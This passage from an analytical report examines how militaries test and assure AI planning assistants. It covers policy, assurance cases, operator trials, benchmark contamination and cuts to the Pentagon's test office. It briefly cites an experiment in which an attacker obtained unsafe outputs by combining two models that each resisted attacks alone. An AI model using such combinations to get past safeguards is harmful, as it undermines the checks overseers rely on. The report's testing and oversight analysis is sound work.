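| Federal law on operational testing | Binding | Covers major programmes, so the assistant may be too small |
| Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 | Binding policy | The instruction sets general rules for operational tests; the manual covers AI but excludes generative AI for now |
| The AI office's 2024 frameworks and the 2025 guidebook | Advice | Recommend testing trust, workload and teamwork with operators |

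The Pentagon's operational test office must by law oversee testing of programmes above certain cost thresholds, and of others that officials designate as major, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets department-wide policy for operational tests, and the department's manual applies that policy to AI. Even binding policy may not guarantee a trial, because the Pentagon can waive rules that are not in statute.

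Large programmes formalise the stopping points in the table above. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, a programme's test plan must give entrance and exit criteria for each phase and identify the data needed for each decision. A small software purchase could do the same in a page or two.

GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies for major and fast-track programmes largely omitted repeated testing and repeated user feedback, both of which AI needs. The policies for software and urgent purchases covered these practices better, and a planning assistant would probably fall under one of them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which concerned Navy agreements on how to collect user feedback.

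Current practice puts more weight on speed. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it provided no office or funding for the work. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it authorises for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry report no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate them.

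Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Its first part, a directive that defence teams have to follow, covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life. It does not appear to set a minimum score for models or a minimum number of operators for a trial, so project teams have to decide how much evidence is enough.

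Suppliers test their models at an earlier stage, in the Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena. A good result there could put a model on a shortlist, but a headquarters that bought the model would still have to find out how its own staff work with it.

### Claims, evidence and argument

A decision to field the assistant needs more than test results. In their August 2026 study of agents in command and control, Richard and colleagues use an assurance case, which consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers have observed, and an argument for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use.

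For the planning assistant, the claim might be that officers in a brigade headquarters catch at least two-thirds of the serious omissions in its drafts. The evidence might be a trial in which 24 officers caught 82 of 96 seeded omissions. The argument has to show that the officers had typical experience, the seeded omissions were like those the assistant makes, the time allowed was realistic and the software has not changed since. If the trial used experienced majors in a quiet room and the headquarters relies on tired captains at night, the claim may be false even though the evidence is sound.

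Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part of the case for agents. They reviewed 26 documents and found that established test methods depend on eight assumptions, including that testers can specify a system's inputs in advance and that repeated trials are independent. Agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that chooses its own sources partly determines its own inputs.

A force should also test the assembled system, because testing each part separately can miss failures that arise when the parts are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a military planning system.

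The proposed solution is to make narrower claims, because no test could show that the assistant is safe for military planning in general. Testers might be able to show that it works for a stated role and type of operation, that it follows sound steps as well as reaching a good answer, that software blocks certain actions unless they are authorised, and that its results vary between runs only within a known range. Where evidence is unavailable, the force would name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and state when the approval expires.

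Richard and colleagues analysed documents and interviewed a dozen or so people, whom they found through personal relationships. They did not test an agent, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. Still, we can see without an experiment that a test of one configuration may provide little information about another.

The case is least complete where it concerns people. One of the eight assumptions is that an operator can supervise the system. To do so, the operator must understand the system accurately and have the authority and time to intervene. Richard and colleagues explain why this assumption is harder to meet with agents, but do not assess how to produce evidence for it. One reason they give is that the 240 practices they collected lack experiments with people. The other is that nobody can tell whether operators rely on a system appropriately without first measuring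 how reliably it behaves.

Richard and colleagues also warn against treating approvals as proof that officers are supervising the system, because approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes routine. Suppose officers' approval rate for the assistant's recommendations rises from 90 to 98 per cent. If 98 per cent of the recommendations are now right, the officers may be checking well. If only 90 per cent are right, they are approving at least eight wrong recommendations in every hundred. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Seeding errors would directly measure how often officers catch wrong recommendations.

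### Why old trials go out of date

A trial of operators measures how particular people perform with particular software, and either can change. When a supplier replaces the model, the new one may be more accurate on average but make different mistakes. For example, officers may have learned that the old assistant gets fuel figures wrong. If the new one gets fuel right but omits conditions set by allied governments, officers who still spend their time checking fuel will catch fewer errors than the old trial predicts.

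An agent with memory can change without any update. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps a picture of the sea around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its inferences alongside sensor observations without marking which is which, so the officer who takes over can't tell how far to trust each item. The version number stays the same as the memory changes, so the usual rule of retesting after a declared change never applies.

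Testers could restore the tested state by wiping the memory, but this would lose the continuity between watches that is one of the reasons for having the system. They could also keep a frozen copy of the system as tested, give it a sample of the live inputs from time to time, and compare its outputs with those of the system in use. A growing difference would show that old results may no longer hold, but finding out whether officers can handle the new behaviour would take another trial.

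Repeating the full trial after every change is unrealistic. If a trial and its analysis take three months and the supplier updates the model monthly, the results will always apply to an old version. It is more practical to rerun the benchmark after every update, and to repeat a short operator trial when the pattern of errors, the display or the officers' role changes. Richard and colleagues say it is unresolved how much change in behaviour should trigger a new test or withdrawal from service.

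The people using a system also change, because officers move to new posts every few years and habits form. CSET recommends certifying units regularly, requiring examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and having an officer in each unit record system flaws and user mistakes. Testers could use those records to choose which errors to seed in the next trial, although the records would leave out any errors the officer didn't notice.

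### CSIS's proposals and the objections

CSIS wants defence organisations to measure uplift rather than output, in units that depend on the job. A logistics staff might measure errors avoided, and a targeting staff the time taken to reach a decision of a given accuracy. CSIS argues that commercial software benchmarks can put a price on each problem solved, while military decisions must balance risk to the force, the mission and the law. It suggests testing AI systems as a force would test junior staff officers, by checking whether they understand the commander's intent and cope with ambiguity.

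CSIS also proposes realistic testbeds with degraded conditions, common protocols for laboratories and vendors, and a shared repository of benchmarks written by universities, nonprofits and others. It expects competition between benchmarks to help hold new models to account. A repository would also save each command from writing its own packets, probably its most immediate benefit.

Uplift studies take a lot of officers' time, as the example above suggests. That is hard to justify for an app that summarises late flights, but easier for a system that proposes targets or plans a campaign. A force could decide how much testing to do based on the harm that a missed error could cause.

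A harder objection to human trials is that new models are released so quickly that the one tested may be obsolete by the time the study is complete. But some findings will probably still apply to the next model if it uses the same screen. For example, a trial can show that officers never open the links to sources, or that a one-click approval button stops them reading the last pages.

A measure can also become less useful once it becomes a target. CSIS praises SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, for its link to economic value. But the research group Epoch AI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the test, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A public repository of staff problems would face the same risk. Uplift measures are also vulnerable, because a unit that has to show it saves time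 can do so by checking less.

Keeping the tests secret prevents suppliers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions or a faulty scoring method. The repository could publish some packets for practice and criticism and keep others secret for purchasing decisions, replacing them regularly. A model that does much better on the published packets than on the secret ones was probably trained on them. Classified packets could stay in a separate set, but reviewers would need clearances, so fewer people could review them independently.

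### Who can run operator trials

Suppliers know their software best and have the most to gain from a good result. The command that wants the system can provide realistic operators, but may be impatient to have it. Military research laboratories have human-factors specialists, such as those who study the Air Force's sprint crews, but the laboratories often help develop the tools. An outside test office is more independent, provided it has enough staff who understand the subject.

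In the United States that office is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to it. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

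Published figures for the office's civilian workforce before the cut range from 82 to 126, because some count people and others count authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82, and Breaking Defense reports that 106 of 126 posts were filled. All the accounts report a reduction to 30 civilian posts. A GAO breakdown shows a partial recovery.

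| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4, then 5 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

On these figures, programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four, even though the office dropped 92 programmes from its list. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also abolished the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the main fast-track route.

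Besides overwork and lost expertise, GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months and that the office had lost some of the secure workspace it needs for classified programmes. These losses would directly affect experiments with operators, which need specialists who can design a fair comparison and space where cleared officers can work.

Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay can harm troops if it leaves them without a useful tool. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned of the loss of independent oversight. GAO's findings concern a higher risk of undetected faults, and it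 did not identify a system that reached troops with such a fault because of the cuts.

The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the part of the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. GAO reports that the department had 378 uses of AI at the time. The individual services and agencies are responsible for most of the implementation, so the three staff do not have to test all 378 systems, but they could not closely examine many of the services' tests.

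A force with so few independent staff could divide the work. The command would provide the officers and the room, and the supplier would keep the software running. The independent testers would choose the seeded errors, hold the scoring key and decide beforehand what result would stop the purchase. They would need far fewer people than if they ran the whole trial, and they would still control the decisions that an interested party could most easily bias.

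Outsiders would still need to see the results. In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped issuing public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The test office had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected its work, and still had not submitted the report by May.
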